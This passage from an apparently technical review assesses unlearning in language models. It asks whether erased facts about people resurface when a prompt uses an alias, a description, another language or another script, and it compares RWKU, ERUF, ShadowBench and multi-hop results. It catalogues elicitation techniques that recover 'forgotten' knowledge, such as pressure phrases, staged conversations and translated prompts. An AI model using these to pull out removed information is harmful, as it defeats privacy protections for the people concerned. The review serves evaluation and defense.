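Some alias scores could be too high even if the model did know the aliases. "Pepe Batlle" shares a surname with the usual name, and some aliases appeared occasionally in the Wikipedia pages used for unlearning. The high scores for gradient ascent are weak evidence about either name, because that method made the model produce gibberish. GPT-4 rated the quality of the model's replies about forgotten people at 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

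The table is therefore compatible with forgetting that carries over completely to the aliases, but also with the aliases still eliciting much of the unlearned information. Asking the original model the alias questions would have taken little effort and resolved much of this uncertainty.

### RWKU's synonym probes

Jin and colleagues largely avoided this problem when they built RWKU. They put their candidate questions to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and kept only those it answered correctly. They filtered the questions in their final wording, which should have removed any that used aliases the model didn't know.

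But RWKU still doesn't isolate the effect of the name, since a synonym probe can also replace the name of another person or abbreviate a place. The main results combine synonym probes with the eight other techniques for drawing out an answer:

| Method | Plain questions | All nine techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| In-context unlearning | 1.9 | 10.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 31.6 | 46.7 |
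| NPO | 21.0 | 24.8 |
| Refusal training | 13.4 | 22.8 |

These scores measure how much of the correct answer appears in the reply, so a lower score means more forgetting. For the three methods that train the model, the scores come from the versions that changed all of its weights. After gradient ascent, the nine techniques together recovered clearly more than plain questions did.

Aliases were probably not the main reason. Jin and colleagues also plotted each technique separately and named four that were effective at drawing out forgotten facts: a command before the question, an encouraging phrase after it, multiple choice, and asking for the target's name instead of supplying it. The four did not include synonyms or questions in French, German or Spanish. This is mild evidence that changing a name does less than changing the form of the question, at least for very famous people.

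### Eleven musical acts without their usual names

*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* reports much larger differences. Its method, ERUF, weakens the internal activity that a model associates with a person. The experiments tested whether ERUF could make Llama-3.1-8B forget ten solo musicians, including Taylor Swift and Eminem, and the band Queen.

The paper compares ERUF with four other methods. SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO, and Opt-Out is designed to remove all of a model's knowledge about a person. LUNAR and ReGLU, like ERUF, work on the model's internal representations. The table gives the percentage "recovery" rate for each kind of prompt. Lower is better, but recovery does not mean a correct answer.

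| Prompt | Original | Opt-Out | SimNPO | ReGLU | LUNAR | ERUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request for a profile | 77.14 | 72.73 | 84.85 | 54.55 | 78.79 | 12.86 |
| Alias only | 88.89 | 73.94 | 87.88 | 93.94 | 69.70 | 22.47 |
| Description only | 69.71 | 52.53 | 85.86 | 81.82 | 71.21 | 21.26 |
| Clue about related works or people | 79.00 | 55.05 | 90.91 | 72.73 | 68.69 | 15.53 |
| Name partly or fully masked | 40.00 | 45.45 | 38.18 | 63.64 | 49.09 | 21.67 |
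| Clue, with the reply in another language | 84.46 | 71.02 | 93.75 | 85.23 | 80.11 | 32.81 |
| Clue, with pressure to answer | 69.73 | 59.39 | 70.91 | 59.39 | 72.73 | 34.05 |
| Clue spread over a staged conversation | 41.85 | 63.03 | 51.52 | 55.76 | 81.82 | 23.50 |
| Clue mixed with a question about someone else | 39.75 | 25.00 | 65.00 | 68.18 | 65.45 | 5.04 |
| Overall | 63.89 | 54.41 | 74.63 | 72.12 | 70.22 | 20.15 |

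ERUF has the lowest recovery rate in every row. Under aliases, the other four methods have recovery rates between 70% and 94%, and ReGLU's is higher than the original model's.

### What counts as a recovery

For each reply $x$, the test computes three quantities. $A(x)$ is 1 if the reply contains the target's usual name or a known alias, which the paper calls an alias hit, and 0 otherwise. $K(x)$ is the share of a list of keywords about the target that appear in the reply. $M(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to words associated with the target over the first eight tokens. A reply counts as a recovery if

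$$A(x) = 1 \quad\text{or}\quad K(x) \ge 0.15 \quad\text{or}\quad M(x) \ge 0.02$$

None of these conditions requires a correct answer. One of the paper's alias-only prompts asks for music-trivia clues about "T. Swift". If the list of aliases includes that form, the reply "I don't know anything about T. Swift" is an alias hit. A reply that correctly says she won a Grammy for Album of the Year, without naming her, is not an alias hit, so it counts as a recovery only if it contains enough keywords or the probabilities are high enough.

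The separate measures can therefore support different conclusions. The first row below comes from the paper's main comparison of the methods, which used ordinary prompts and gives no figure for the original model. All numbers are percentages.

| Measure | Original | Opt-Out | SimNPO | ReGLU | LUNAR | ERUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies naming the target, ordinary prompts | not given | 50.00 | 72.73 | 1.52 | 56.06 | 1.10 |
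| Alias hits, alias-only prompts | 57.78 | 37.58 | 55.76 | 36.97 | 38.18 | 7.87 |
| Alias hits, all recovery prompts | 31.95 | 21.78 | 36.23 | 9.57 | 33.99 | 9.54 |
| Average share of keywords, all recovery prompts | 16.53 | 13.57 | 21.46 | 18.28 | 16.08 | 4.63 |

ReGLU and ERUF score almost the same on alias hits across all the recovery prompts. But replies from the ReGLU model contain about four times as many keywords as those from the ERUF model, and slightly more than those from the original model. ReGLU seems to have taught the model to avoid saying the name but keep talking about the person.

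The first row also shows that Opt-Out, SimNPO and LUNAR didn't work well even on ordinary prompts. After unlearning, the model still named the target in at least half of its replies. High recovery under aliases is therefore expected for these methods and isn't evidence of surface-form unlearning, which requires unlearning to succeed under the usual name.

Only ReGLU and ERUF pass that first test. ReGLU's recovery rate is 71% of the original model's for a direct profile and 106% with an alias, which is the pattern surface-form unlearning would produce. The corresponding figures for ERUF are 17% and 25%, so it lost some of its effect under aliases but kept most of it.

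This comparison calls for caution. The prompts are not closely matched, and ReGLU also damaged the model, raising its perplexity on unrelated text (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word) by 51%. The methods also don't seem to have been tested on the same prompts. The alias-only percentages are consistent with totals of 90 prompts for the original model, 165 for each of the four rival methods and 89 for ERUF. According to the paper, the original model, Opt-Out and ERUF all answered the same 1,474 prompts, but no whole number of recoveries out of 90 gives Opt-Out's 73.94%.

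This makes it hard to interpret the rise in overall recovery from 63.89% to 74.63% after SimNPO. SimNPO may have made the model produce more text about the targets, or the prompts used with it may have been easier. The rise doesn't show that unlearning gave the model new knowledge.

A second test in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* is better in this respect, because all six models answered the same 750 prompts. Some of these prompts replaced the usual name with an alias, a partial name, a description, a clue or a mask. On those prompts, replies contained a name for the target 31.1% of the time for the original model, 31.8% for Opt-Out, 35.3% for SimNPO, 26.7% for LUNAR, 15.2% for ReGLU and 7.0% for ERUF. The best two methods rank in the same order as before. But the prompts mix aliases with descriptions, so these figures can't show how much the aliases contributed.

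### How much ERUF leaves behind

The paper also compares ERUF with the original model on RWKU-style prompts. On direct requests for a profile, the share of replies containing a name for the target fell from 82.2% to zero. On prompts that used aliases, it fell from 78.6% to 16.1%, about a fifth of the original rate. Some of that 16.1% could come from the model repeating the alias in the prompt, but that would also have happened before unlearning.

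A stricter check used RWKU's own questions, which have correct answers. Only four of the musicians appear in both datasets: Ariana Grande, Beyoncé, Kanye West and Taylor Swift. The average overlap between reply and correct answer changed as follows:

| RWKU questions | Before ERUF | After ERUF | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the blank | 0.788 | 0.601 | 76% |
| Plain questions | 0.742 | 0.362 | 49% |
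| Nine techniques for drawing out the answer | 0.539 | 0.281 | 52% |

At least half of the overlap remains, although the model had nearly stopped naming the targets. On factual questions in the RWKU-style test, for instance, the share of replies that named the target fell from 72.0% to 2.0%. Some of the remaining overlap may come from guesses. Still, ERUF looks much less thorough when scored on correct answers. Four singers are too few to say how far this holds for other people.

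General damage to the model may also explain part of ERUF's success. According to the paper, the method can suppress information about related musicians it was not meant to affect. If the model now generates less about pop music in general, both keywords and names will appear less often when prompts use aliases, and only a control group could show how much of the drop is specific to the targets.

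### Questions in other languages

Translating a question changes nearly all its words but often leaves the name unchanged. "Wilhelm Wattenbach" is written the same way in English, Spanish and French. If a model has only learned to stop answering when that name appears, it may stop in all three languages, and the translated questions would then make the unlearning look more thorough than it is.

Liu and colleagues made the model forget two people at a time, then translated their questions into Spanish and French. Most methods scored within about five points of their English result. Gradient ascent fell the most, from 88.30 in English to 81.12 in French. The largest rise was for a form of in-context unlearning, which went from 82.94 in English to 90.11 in Spanish.

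In that case the model still had all the facts. Translation didn't bring them out, but they came out when the researchers put up to 100 ordinary questions and answers about other people before the question, and the method's score fell to 5.00. A method can therefore score well in a second language without having removed anything.

Skow and colleagues tested far more languages. They trained 81 models on the test facts, one for each combination of three model families and 27 languages. They then used unlearning to remove the facts from each model in the language it had learned them in, and tested it in 173 others, counting a language in a second script as a separate one. The table shows the percentage of the acquired knowledge that unlearning removed, so 100 means that the model does no better than one that never saw the facts.

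| | SimNPO | Gradient difference | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer in the unlearning language | 97.2 | 99.7 | 100.2 |
| Only the question in another language | 91.0 | 96.4 | 91.1 |
| Question and answer in another language | 81.8 | 110.5 | 63.5 |
| Other languages with at least 90% removed | 30.0 | 71.1 | 18.0 |
| Knowledge left in the worst language | 49.2 | 26.2 | 75.4 |

RMU disrupts the model's internal activity on the material to be forgotten. It appeared to work perfectly in the language used for unlearning, and it left only about 9% of the knowledge when only the question changed language. When the answer changed language too, it left over a third. Gradient difference exceeded 100% in that case.

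Unlearning also worked less well in some languages than the averages suggest. With RMU, three quarters of the knowledge remained in the worst language. Russian was the worst language more often than any other (27 of the 70 models that allowed the comparison). Skow and colleagues counted only languages in which the model had clearly acquired the facts before unlearning, so these failures, unlike those in the Liu test, involve knowledge the model had.

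ERUF's results also suggest that the language of the reply matters. The recovery rate was 21% for prompts that used descriptions, 16% for prompts that used clues about related works or people, and 33% for prompts that gave a clue and asked for a reply in another language. This is weak evidence because the prompts were not matched.

### Separating the name from the language

A change of script usually changes the spelling of the name as well. In another experiment, Skow and colleagues trained models on the facts in six languages, unlearned them with SimNPO in three, and measured what was left in the other three. They did this for every possible choice of three languages. The average percentages left were:

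| Languages | Qwen | Aya | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, German, Indonesian, Swahili, Turkish, Vietnamese | 32.99 | 24.97 | 34.66 |
| English, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Chinese | 41.94 | 41.38 | 53.69 |
| English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali, Swahili | 48.60 | 39.85 | 48.71 |

In every model family, less knowledge survived in the first row, where all the languages use the Latin alphabet. This may be because forgetting is partly tied to the spelling of the name, because such languages also share other words, or because the models are better at connecting some languages than others. The results in the table are consistent with all three explanations.

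The Hindi tests change only the script, not the language. Hindi speakers normally write in the Devanagari script but can also use Latin letters. In one example, a model unlearned facts through questions in Latin letters, including one about the main genre of an invented author, Kalkidan Abera. The probability of the right answer to that question fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. For the same question in Devanagari, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

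The result held when Skow and colleagues repeated the comparison in 16 runs, with two model families, two unlearning methods and both directions of change. They scored 318 facts about 20 authors, and the answers stayed in Devanagari throughout. Unlearning suppressed the right answer much more when training and test questions used the same script. On a logarithmic scale, the extra suppression was 6.05 for SimNPO, a factor of about 420 in probability, and 8.26 for RMU.

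This result is the clearest evidence here that a fact can survive in a different written form. It doesn't show the effect of changing the name alone, because every word of the question changed script along with the author's name. The model may have learned to react to the name in Latin letters, or to Hindi questions in Latin letters about any of these authors.

Skow and colleagues came close to testing a change of name on its own. One of their 25 categories of rewording replaces a named person or thing with another expression for the same one. However, their ranking of which rewordings leave the most knowledge accessible covers only nine categories and omits this one, probably because the questions for the ranking came from TOFU, whose invented authors have no systematic aliases. Changes to modal verbs ranked first.

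Of these four papers, only the one by Liu and colleagues gives results for questions in which nothing but the name changes, and it covers nine people. In a better test, the tester would ask each question in English and Spanish, under the usual name and under an alias, and keep only facts that the original model knew in all four versions. The unlearning depends on the name if the fact survives only under the alias, in both languages, and on the language if the fact survives only in Spanish, under both names.

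To test a different script, the tester can respell only the name in a question. For example, "What is Давид Гетта's occupation?" spells David Guetta's name in Cyrillic. If the model answers "DJ" to this but not to the same question with the name in its English spelling, the difference can't come from the rest of the wording.

The language results also give some idea of what it might cost to unlearn a fact under many names at once. On average over nine models that knew the facts in six languages, Skow and colleagues found the following:

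| Languages used for unlearning | Answers that fully revealed the facts | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% |
| Best choice of three | 19.6% | 12.9% |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% |

Covering every language stopped most of the leaks but produced more than five times as much gibberish. Adding aliases to a forget set may be less harmful, since it changes only a word or two in each question. None of the four papers measured that harm.

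## Results when a description replaces the name

A tester can also identify the person by a fact instead of a name, for example by asking where the author of *The Shining* was born. A model may have learned facts about Jack Back directly from pages that use that name, but it has probably read few pages that say where "the author of *The Shining*" was born. It usually has to work out that the description fits Stephen King and then recall his birthplace.

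The extra step makes wrong answers harder to interpret, because the model may have lost either King's birthplace or the knowledge that he wrote the book. If the developer wanted to remove everything about King, including his authorship, the model may answer wrongly because it no longer connects him to the book, even though it still knows his birthplace.

Right answers are also harder to interpret, because a description can give away part of the answer. Asking for the occupation of the author of *The Shining* would be pointless, since the description already states it. Shah and colleagues give a subtler example, a question that asks for the author popularly known as the King of Horror. The question already contains the surname in the answer, "Stephen King".

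Many description tests ask for the forgotten name, as in "Who wrote *The Shining*?", instead of another fact about the person. A model that has only learned to avoid the words "Stephen King" would fail this question but might still give the birthplace of the book's author.

### Questions drawn from the model's own knowledge

Shah and colleagues built their questions from what the model knew before unlearning. They prompted it for information about a person and split its answers into single facts, such as (Stephen King, wrote, *The Shining*). Then they did the same for the people and things in those facts, which produced a graph of connected facts. To keep the graph small, they expanded fewer items in each round. If the first round adds $b_0$ items, round $i$ after it adds

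$$b_i = b_0\,\alpha^i$$

where $\alpha$ is a number below 1. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the average graph for a person in RWKU had about 58 items after one round and 141 after three. The model also rated how relevant each fact was to the person, and judged whether two names meant the same thing so that the researchers could merge them.

A path through the graph becomes a question, and each fact along the path is a hop:

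- One hop: Who wrote *The Shining*?
- Two hops: Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?
- Three hops: Who is married to the author of the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?

The three-hop example is closest to the test described above, because a description replaces King's name and the answer is another fact about him. In the shorter examples, the answer is his name.

Shah and colleagues sampled 100 questions of each kind and, according to the paper, used only those that the original model answered correctly. They tested 12 unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of right answers for six of the methods and the average for all 12:

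| | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6 | 97.2 | 84.1 |
| Logit difference | 11.2 | 18.7 | 28.1 |
| In-context unlearning | 14.7 | 19.2 | 28.5 |
| NPO | 16.2 | 22.9 | 30.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 19.3 | 23.8 | 31.2 |
| Training to prefer "I don't know" | 22.1 | 30.9 | 34.6 |
| Task vectors | 28.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 |
| Average of all 12 methods | 20.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 |

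Logit difference trains a second model on the forget set and subtracts its logits from the main model's. The task vector method trains the model further on the forget set, then moves its weights in the opposite direction.

Accuracy rose with each hop for all 12 methods. The averages were similar for two other models, Phi-4-mini and Granite 3.2, and for the invented authors in TOFU. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* also found that multi-hop questions made lost knowledge easier to recover for five methods and most of the models it tested.

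The original model's scores are puzzling, since they should all be 100% if the filter removed every question it got wrong. If the scores come from unfiltered questions, the trend is stronger than it looks. Dividing by the original model's scores gives survival rates of about 20%, 28% and 40%.

But the rise doesn't show that removing a name brings back a lost fact. The questions with more hops are not longer versions of the one-hop questions, so the three groups may cover different facts, and some longer paths may end in facts that unlearning affected less, whatever the wording. Shah and colleagues suggest that unlearning mainly disrupts the route the model uses for direct questions, but their only evidence is one example about King. A better comparison would take facts that the unlearned model can no longer give in answer to a one-hop question and ask for them with more hops.

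The number of people is also very small. Each result is the average of three runs, and each run unlearned two people (1% of the targets), so the results cover at most six people.

Shah and colleagues also did not report how often a model that never learned the facts would guess right. This is easy to measure on TOFU, where the one-hop average was 20.6%. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested a model never trained on the facts, and it got about 17% on TOFU's own questions. The scoring was different, but the comparison suggests guessing could account for much of the one-hop score.

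### Aliases for the book, not the author

Shah and colleagues also put aliases into their two-hop questions. Average accuracy rose from 27.0% to 29.4%, and every method's accuracy rose by between 1.2 and 5.2 points. The original model's score barely changed (97.2% and 97.4%).

The apparent recovery of forgotten facts under aliases can't show whether a fact about King survives under another name for him, because the aliases were for the intermediate entities. In a question about the author of the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance, the alias would replace a name such as "Jack Torrance". The question never contained King's name, so an alias couldn't replace it.

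This result may show a side effect of unlearning. Training the model to forget King probably also weakens its handling of the titles and characters in the forget set, and another name for a character might avoid some of that damage. Telling the model to solve the question step by step made almost no difference, with an average of 26.9%.

### From the fact back to the name

The direction of a question may matter more than its number of hops. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, unlearned facts from Wikidata using only direct questions, such as which prize Einstein won. They then tested inverse questions, which go from the answer back to the subject, and multi-hop questions, such as which physicist who developed relativity won a Nobel Prize. The table shows the overlap between the model's reply and the correct answer, from 0 to 1:

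| Question | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after NPO | Mistral, before | Mistral, after NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.926 | 0.365 | 0.747 | 0.008 |
| Inverse | 0.904 | 0.791 | 0.636 | 0.270 |
| Multi-hop | 0.888 | 0.594 | 0.418 | 0.002 |

On Llama 3, multi-hop questions kept about two thirds of their original overlap and direct questions kept about two fifths, which fits the trend Shah and colleagues found. On Mistral, the multi-hop answers disappeared as completely as the direct ones, so a longer question does not always get around unlearning. Inverse questions leaked the most on both models.

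One explanation is that the model learns a fact and its reverse separately. A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B, a related failure that researchers call the reversal curse. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) studied training methods that reduce this failure and compared the model's internal activity for a fact and its reverse. The two remained far apart, which suggests that even a model that can answer in both directions stores them separately.

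If so, unlearning "Stephen King wrote *The Shining*" could leave "*The Shining* is by Stephen King" largely intact. A correct answer to "Who wrote *The Shining*?" would still be a leak, but it would be weak evidence of whether the model can give other facts about King when a prompt uses a different name or description for him.

### ShadowBench

Maharjan and Liu designed ShadowBench to test whether a model can connect two facts about a person whom the question never names. For example, a model is told that the subject founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000 and must choose which of four other facts is about the same person. The correct answer is that the subject founded Amazon and used to run it. Random guessing scores 25%.

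The facts come from a January 2023 copy of Wikipedia and concern people in technology, tennis players and actors. Maharjan and Liu replaced each person's name and any "he" or "she" with "the subject", and checked by hand that every description fitted only one person. They revised the questions twice to remove shortcuts the models could use. In the first version, a pronoun could rule out some options. The second version removed the pronouns and took the wrong options from people within 25 years of the subject, but terms such as "Best Actress" still revealed the subject's gender. In the final version, the wrong options describe people of the same gender and popularity group as the subject. Qwen3-8B's score on well-known actors fell from 57% in the first version to 48% in the second and 44% in the third.

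Some hints probably remain. The matching doesn't cover nationality or employer, for instance, so a model might choose an option because it concerns the same country or company as the question.

To measure what the name contributes, Maharjan and Liu put it back into the same questions. This is a well-matched comparison, since the description and the options stay the same. The table gives the percentage of right answers with the name and without it, for models that had not undergone unlearning:

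| People | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, well known | 74.5 → 62.0 | 97.6 → 92.5 | 98.8 → 96.1 |
| Technology, obscure | 56.7 → 56.7 | 89.1 → 76.6 | 91.6 → 80.7 |
| Tennis, well known | 58.0 → 47.8 | 93.4 → 87.3 | 93.4 → 88.1 |
| Tennis, obscure | 56.6 → 53.6 | 85.1 → 78.0 | 84.8 → 79.1 |
| Actors, well known | 54.1 → 44.0 | 96.8 → 95.4 | 99.1 → 98.5 |
| Actors, obscure | 40.3 → 41.0 | 77.6 → 56.9 | 78.4 → 61.7 |

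Maharjan and Liu conclude that models' knowledge is tied to names. That is a strong conclusion for the two commercial models, whose losses on well-known people were fairly small, between 0.6 and 6.1 points. They lost more on obscure people, and GPT-5.4 lost more than 20 points on obscure actors. Qwen3-8B lost more on well-known people, perhaps because it knew too little about obscure people for the name to help much.

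These models could reason in writing before they chose an option, which often lets a model replace the description with the name. In the Blue Origin example, Qwen3-8B first wrote that the founder was Jeff Bezos and then looked for an option that fitted him.

### Unlearning Elon Musk

Maharjan and Liu then tried to make Qwen3-8B forget Elon Musk. Their forget set had 300 questions and answers, all of which contained his name. For the test they kept only the ShadowBench questions that the original model got right by identifying Musk, so it scored 100% on both accuracy and naming him in its reasoning. The results were as follows:

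| | Original | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers about Musk | 100% | 58.4% | 68.8% | 64.9% |
| Right answers about other people | 100% | 76.8% | 73.7% | 75.8% |
| Reasoning traces that name Musk | 100% | 93.5% | 89.6% | 92.2% |
| Perplexity on facts about Musk | 2.5 | 128 | 70 | 2,531 |
| Perplexity on general text | 5.0 | 13.1 | 11.6 | 34.2 |

After NPO, the model still correctly answered 64.9% of the questions that described Musk without naming him, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on questions about other people had also fallen, so some of the loss was general damage. Corrected for guessing, its accuracy was about 53% on these Musk questions and 68% on the questions about others. The model therefore kept nearly four fifths of the accuracy on these Musk questions that general damage alone would have left.

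The percentages are consistent with 77 questions about Musk. The questions are not independent, because ShadowBench pairs every fact about a person with every other fact. Ten facts produce 90 questions, so a few facts that the model retains well could account for many right answers.

The name "Elon Musk" appeared in 92.2% of the reasoning traces after NPO. In one trace, the model named him while connecting the Hyperloop, a transport idea, with the brain-implant company Neuralink. This shows a description can still lead the model to the name. But the measure counts every trace that contains the name, even if the model considers Musk and rejects him. Maharjan and Liu don't report how often the model named him when asked about other technology founders, which would show whether he was just its usual guess.

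Other evidence also suggests that a model's reasoning can reveal information missing from its final answer. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) used RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from a reasoning model and found sensitive information in 19.7% of its traces. But *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) warns that such measurements can be confounded, so tests that look for a name in a trace need controls, just as tests that look for a correct answer do.

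Maharjan and Liu tested whether the model was using the name. They asked Qwen3-8B 50 questions it had already answered correctly, this time telling it not to mention the subject's name in its reasoning. Accuracy fell from 100% to 63%. Writing the name probably helped, but the instruction may also have disrupted the model's reasoning in other ways, and accuracy can fall whenever a model is retested only on questions it got right. Telling the model to avoid an unrelated word would have shown how much of the drop had to do with the name. Still, 63% is far above chance, so the model often didn't need to write the name.

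### What a damaged model can show

NPO raised perplexity from 2.5 to 2,531, which means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens fell from about 40% to about 0.04%. The damage extended beyond Musk to the facts that the model was supposed to keep, where perplexity rose from 3.2 to 466 and the mean probability fell from about 31% to 0.2%.

Damage of this kind makes wrong answers weaker evidence of forgetting, but a damaged model that still scores 64.9% on four-option questions must be using some information, whether knowledge of Musk or hints in the options. By contrast, Llama 3 after NPO answered 35.0% of the questions about Musk correctly and 36.5% of those about other people. Both scores are close to chance, and since the loss was similar for other people, the low score for Musk is not evidence of targeted forgetting.

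Maharjan and Liu describe the unlearning as a filter on direct questions that leaves the underlying knowledge in place. For this to be right, the unlearned model must fail when a question contains Musk's name, and their evidence that it does is mixed. When they asked Qwen3-8B direct questions, the overlap between its replies and the correct answers was only 0.311 before unlearning. It fell to 0.112 after NPO, but only to 0.272 after gradient ascent and 0.282 after gradient difference.

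Even the NPO drop may not reflect forgetting. With a gentler setting, one pass through the training data cut the overlap to 0.100, while perplexity on the facts about Musk rose only from 2.5 to 2.8. Overlap on the facts to be kept fell just as far, from 0.272 to 0.092. The training seems to have changed how the model worded all its replies.

The direct questions named Musk and asked for free answers, while the name-free questions offered four options, so the difference in results could come from the format instead of the missing name. Maharjan and Liu put the name back into the multiple-choice questions, which would separate these two explanations, but they report the results only for models without unlearning. Running the same test on the unlearned Qwen3-8B would show whether Musk's name prevents the model from giving answers that it gives when he is only described.

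### Famous and obscure people

Maharjan and Liu repeated the NPO test on Qwen3-8B with people from each of their groups:

| People | Right answers, well known | Traces naming the person, well known | Right answers, obscure | Traces naming the person, obscure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 64.9% | 92.2% | 90.0% | 0% |
| Tennis | 79.0% | 74.0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Actors | 36.6% | 76.7% | 62.5% | 0% |

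For well-known people, the model usually reconstructed the name from the description, but this didn't always lead to a correct answer. For actors, it named the target in 76.7% of the traces but got only 36.6% of the answers right.

For obscure people, the model never wrote the name but still chose the right option most of the time. Maharjan and Liu attribute this to the model linking the two facts directly, without going through the name. They consider this the greater privacy risk because a filter for forbidden names would not catch it. Such a model might meet a standard based on delisting, which covers only a person's names, but fail one based on erasure.

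The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Obscure people in ShadowBench have about eight to eleven questions each on average, and a score of 62.5% could be five right answers out of eight. With so few questions, similarities between the question and the right option could affect the score a good deal.

The meaning of the 0% is also unclear. If these questions passed the same filter as those about Musk, the original model named the obscure people, and unlearning removed the names but kept the link between the facts. Otherwise, the model may never have been able to name them. The paper doesn't report how often the model named the people in these groups before unlearning, which would show which explanation is right.

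### Did the model remember the fact or infer it?

After unlearning, a model may infer the right answer from facts it was allowed to keep. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If the model still knows that Mount Fuji has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, it can work out the forgotten fact. This problem affects alias tests too, but it is more serious for descriptions, because each description supplies a fact to reason from.

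Wei and colleagues measured how much such support remains. They made each of two models unlearn 200 facts, then asked the models about related facts up to three steps away. Another model, o4-mini, rated from 0 to 5 how well someone could infer the forgotten fact from what was left. Counting the related facts lowered the effectiveness score for unlearning, by over 30% in more than half of the settings. With one version of NPO on Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the score fell from 0.389 to 0.244, where 1 means nothing was left to infer the fact from.

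In one case the unlearned fact was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model still linked the firm to Brookfield Office Properties, and linked that company to Brookfield Place as its owner. These links make the unlearned fact a good guess but don't prove it, since a company can own buildings by many architects. The study also measures what o4-mini could infer, which may be more than the unlearned model would infer when answering a question.

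Whether inference counts as a failure depends on what the developer promised. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) sets a strict standard, under which nobody should be able to deduce the fact from what remains. Let $\mathcal{K}$ be everything the model knew, $U$ the facts that unlearning removed and $\mathcal{R}$ a set of rules for deducing one fact from others. Unlearning a fact $k$ succeeds only if

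$$\mathcal{K} \setminus U \;\not\vdash_{\mathcal{R}}\; k$$

which means that the rules can't derive $k$ from the remaining facts. Someone who wants his occupation removed has good reason to prefer this standard, because he is no better off if the model deduces it. But it can require the developer to remove many harmless facts. Wei and colleagues found that when unlearning left most of the neighbouring knowledge intact, it usually left much of the support for the forgotten fact intact as well.

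An inferred answer is not a failure under the usual definition of unlearning, because a model trained only on the retain set could make the same inference. A tester who wants to know whether the original fact survived therefore has to determine whether the model remembered the answer or inferred it.

The objection fits some results better than others. When a model names the author of the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance, it can use a retained fact to get from Torrance to *The Shining*. But to get from the book to Stephen King, it normally has to know who wrote the book, which was part of what it should have forgotten. The main alternative is that the model guessed, since King is an obvious answer to a question about a horror novel. The objection is stronger for ShadowBench, where a model could match two facts because they concern similar businesses.

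A retain model asked the same description questions would serve as a control. If it scores as well as the unlearned model, inference and guessing are enough to explain the score. If the unlearned model scores clearly better, some of the forgotten information probably survived. This control is practical only with invented people.

*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* comes close to this control. It trained models that take text and images on 60 invented people and then unlearned five of them. The table shows one result for a model called Qwen3-VL-4B, using a method that changes only the weights most involved in language. The last column applies the formula from Skow and colleagues, which subtracts what a never-trained model gets right:

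| Task | Never trained | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Knowledge left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a fact about a named or pictured person | 10.5% | 98.6% | 44.8% | 39% |
| Identify a person from a fact, record or picture | 20.9% | 70.0% | 49.1% | 57% |
| Combine several clues about a person | 24.4% | 71.1% | 75.6% | 110% |

The unlearned model lost most of its ability to give facts about a person but none of its ability to combine clues. Guessing can't explain the difference, but inference might, because the unlearned model had seen the profiles of the other 55 people and could use their relationships to the five targets. The never-trained model had seen none of the profiles. Comparing the unlearned model with one trained only on those 55 profiles could rule out this explanation.

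For real people, a tester can at least look for possible inferences. Dahal and colleagues chose the retained facts in their test so that no short chain in Wikidata led from them to the forgotten fact. This check doesn't cover everything else the model had read. A tester could also list the related facts that the unlearned model still gives, show them to another model that doesn't know the target fact, and ask it the description question. If that model can't find the answer, inference from those facts becomes a less likely explanation for the unlearned model's answer.

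## How a model gets from a name to a fact

After a model unlearns a fact under a person's usual name, it sometimes still gives the fact under an alias and sometimes does not. The difference must come from what the model does between reading a name and producing an answer. Researchers understand these steps fairly well for a single name, but less well for two names for the same person.

### From the name to the answer

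Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "David Guetta works as a". It splits the text into tokens, perhaps with "etta" as the last token of the name, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The hidden states pass through layers (32 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models).

Each layer adds to a hidden state twice. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then adds information that depends on what the hidden state now contains. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the hidden state that enters layer $\ell$, then

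$$r_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell, \qquad h_\ell = r_\ell + \mathrm{FFN}_\ell$$

After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state of the final token, "a", to predict the next word.

The usual account of how facts enter this process comes from two studies of GPT-style models. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing. They added random noise to the name so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original hidden state at one token and one layer at a time. If the answer came back, that hidden state had carried the information needed. Restoring the last token of the name in the middle layers was especially effective. In 2023, Mor Geva and colleagues blocked attention between chosen tokens to find out when information moves from the name to the end of the sentence. Applied to David Guetta, the combined account has three steps:

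1. In the early layers, attention gathers the parts of the name at "etta", so that this hidden state represents the whole name.
2. Feed-forward networks in the early and middle layers add facts about him to the same hidden state, such as that he is French and a DJ.
3. In later layers, attention at the final token, which has taken in the words "works as", fetches "DJ" from the hidden state at "etta".

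Tracing shows where information passes through the model, but *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) cites earlier evidence that tracing is a poor guide to which layers to change.

### A shared representation or separate links

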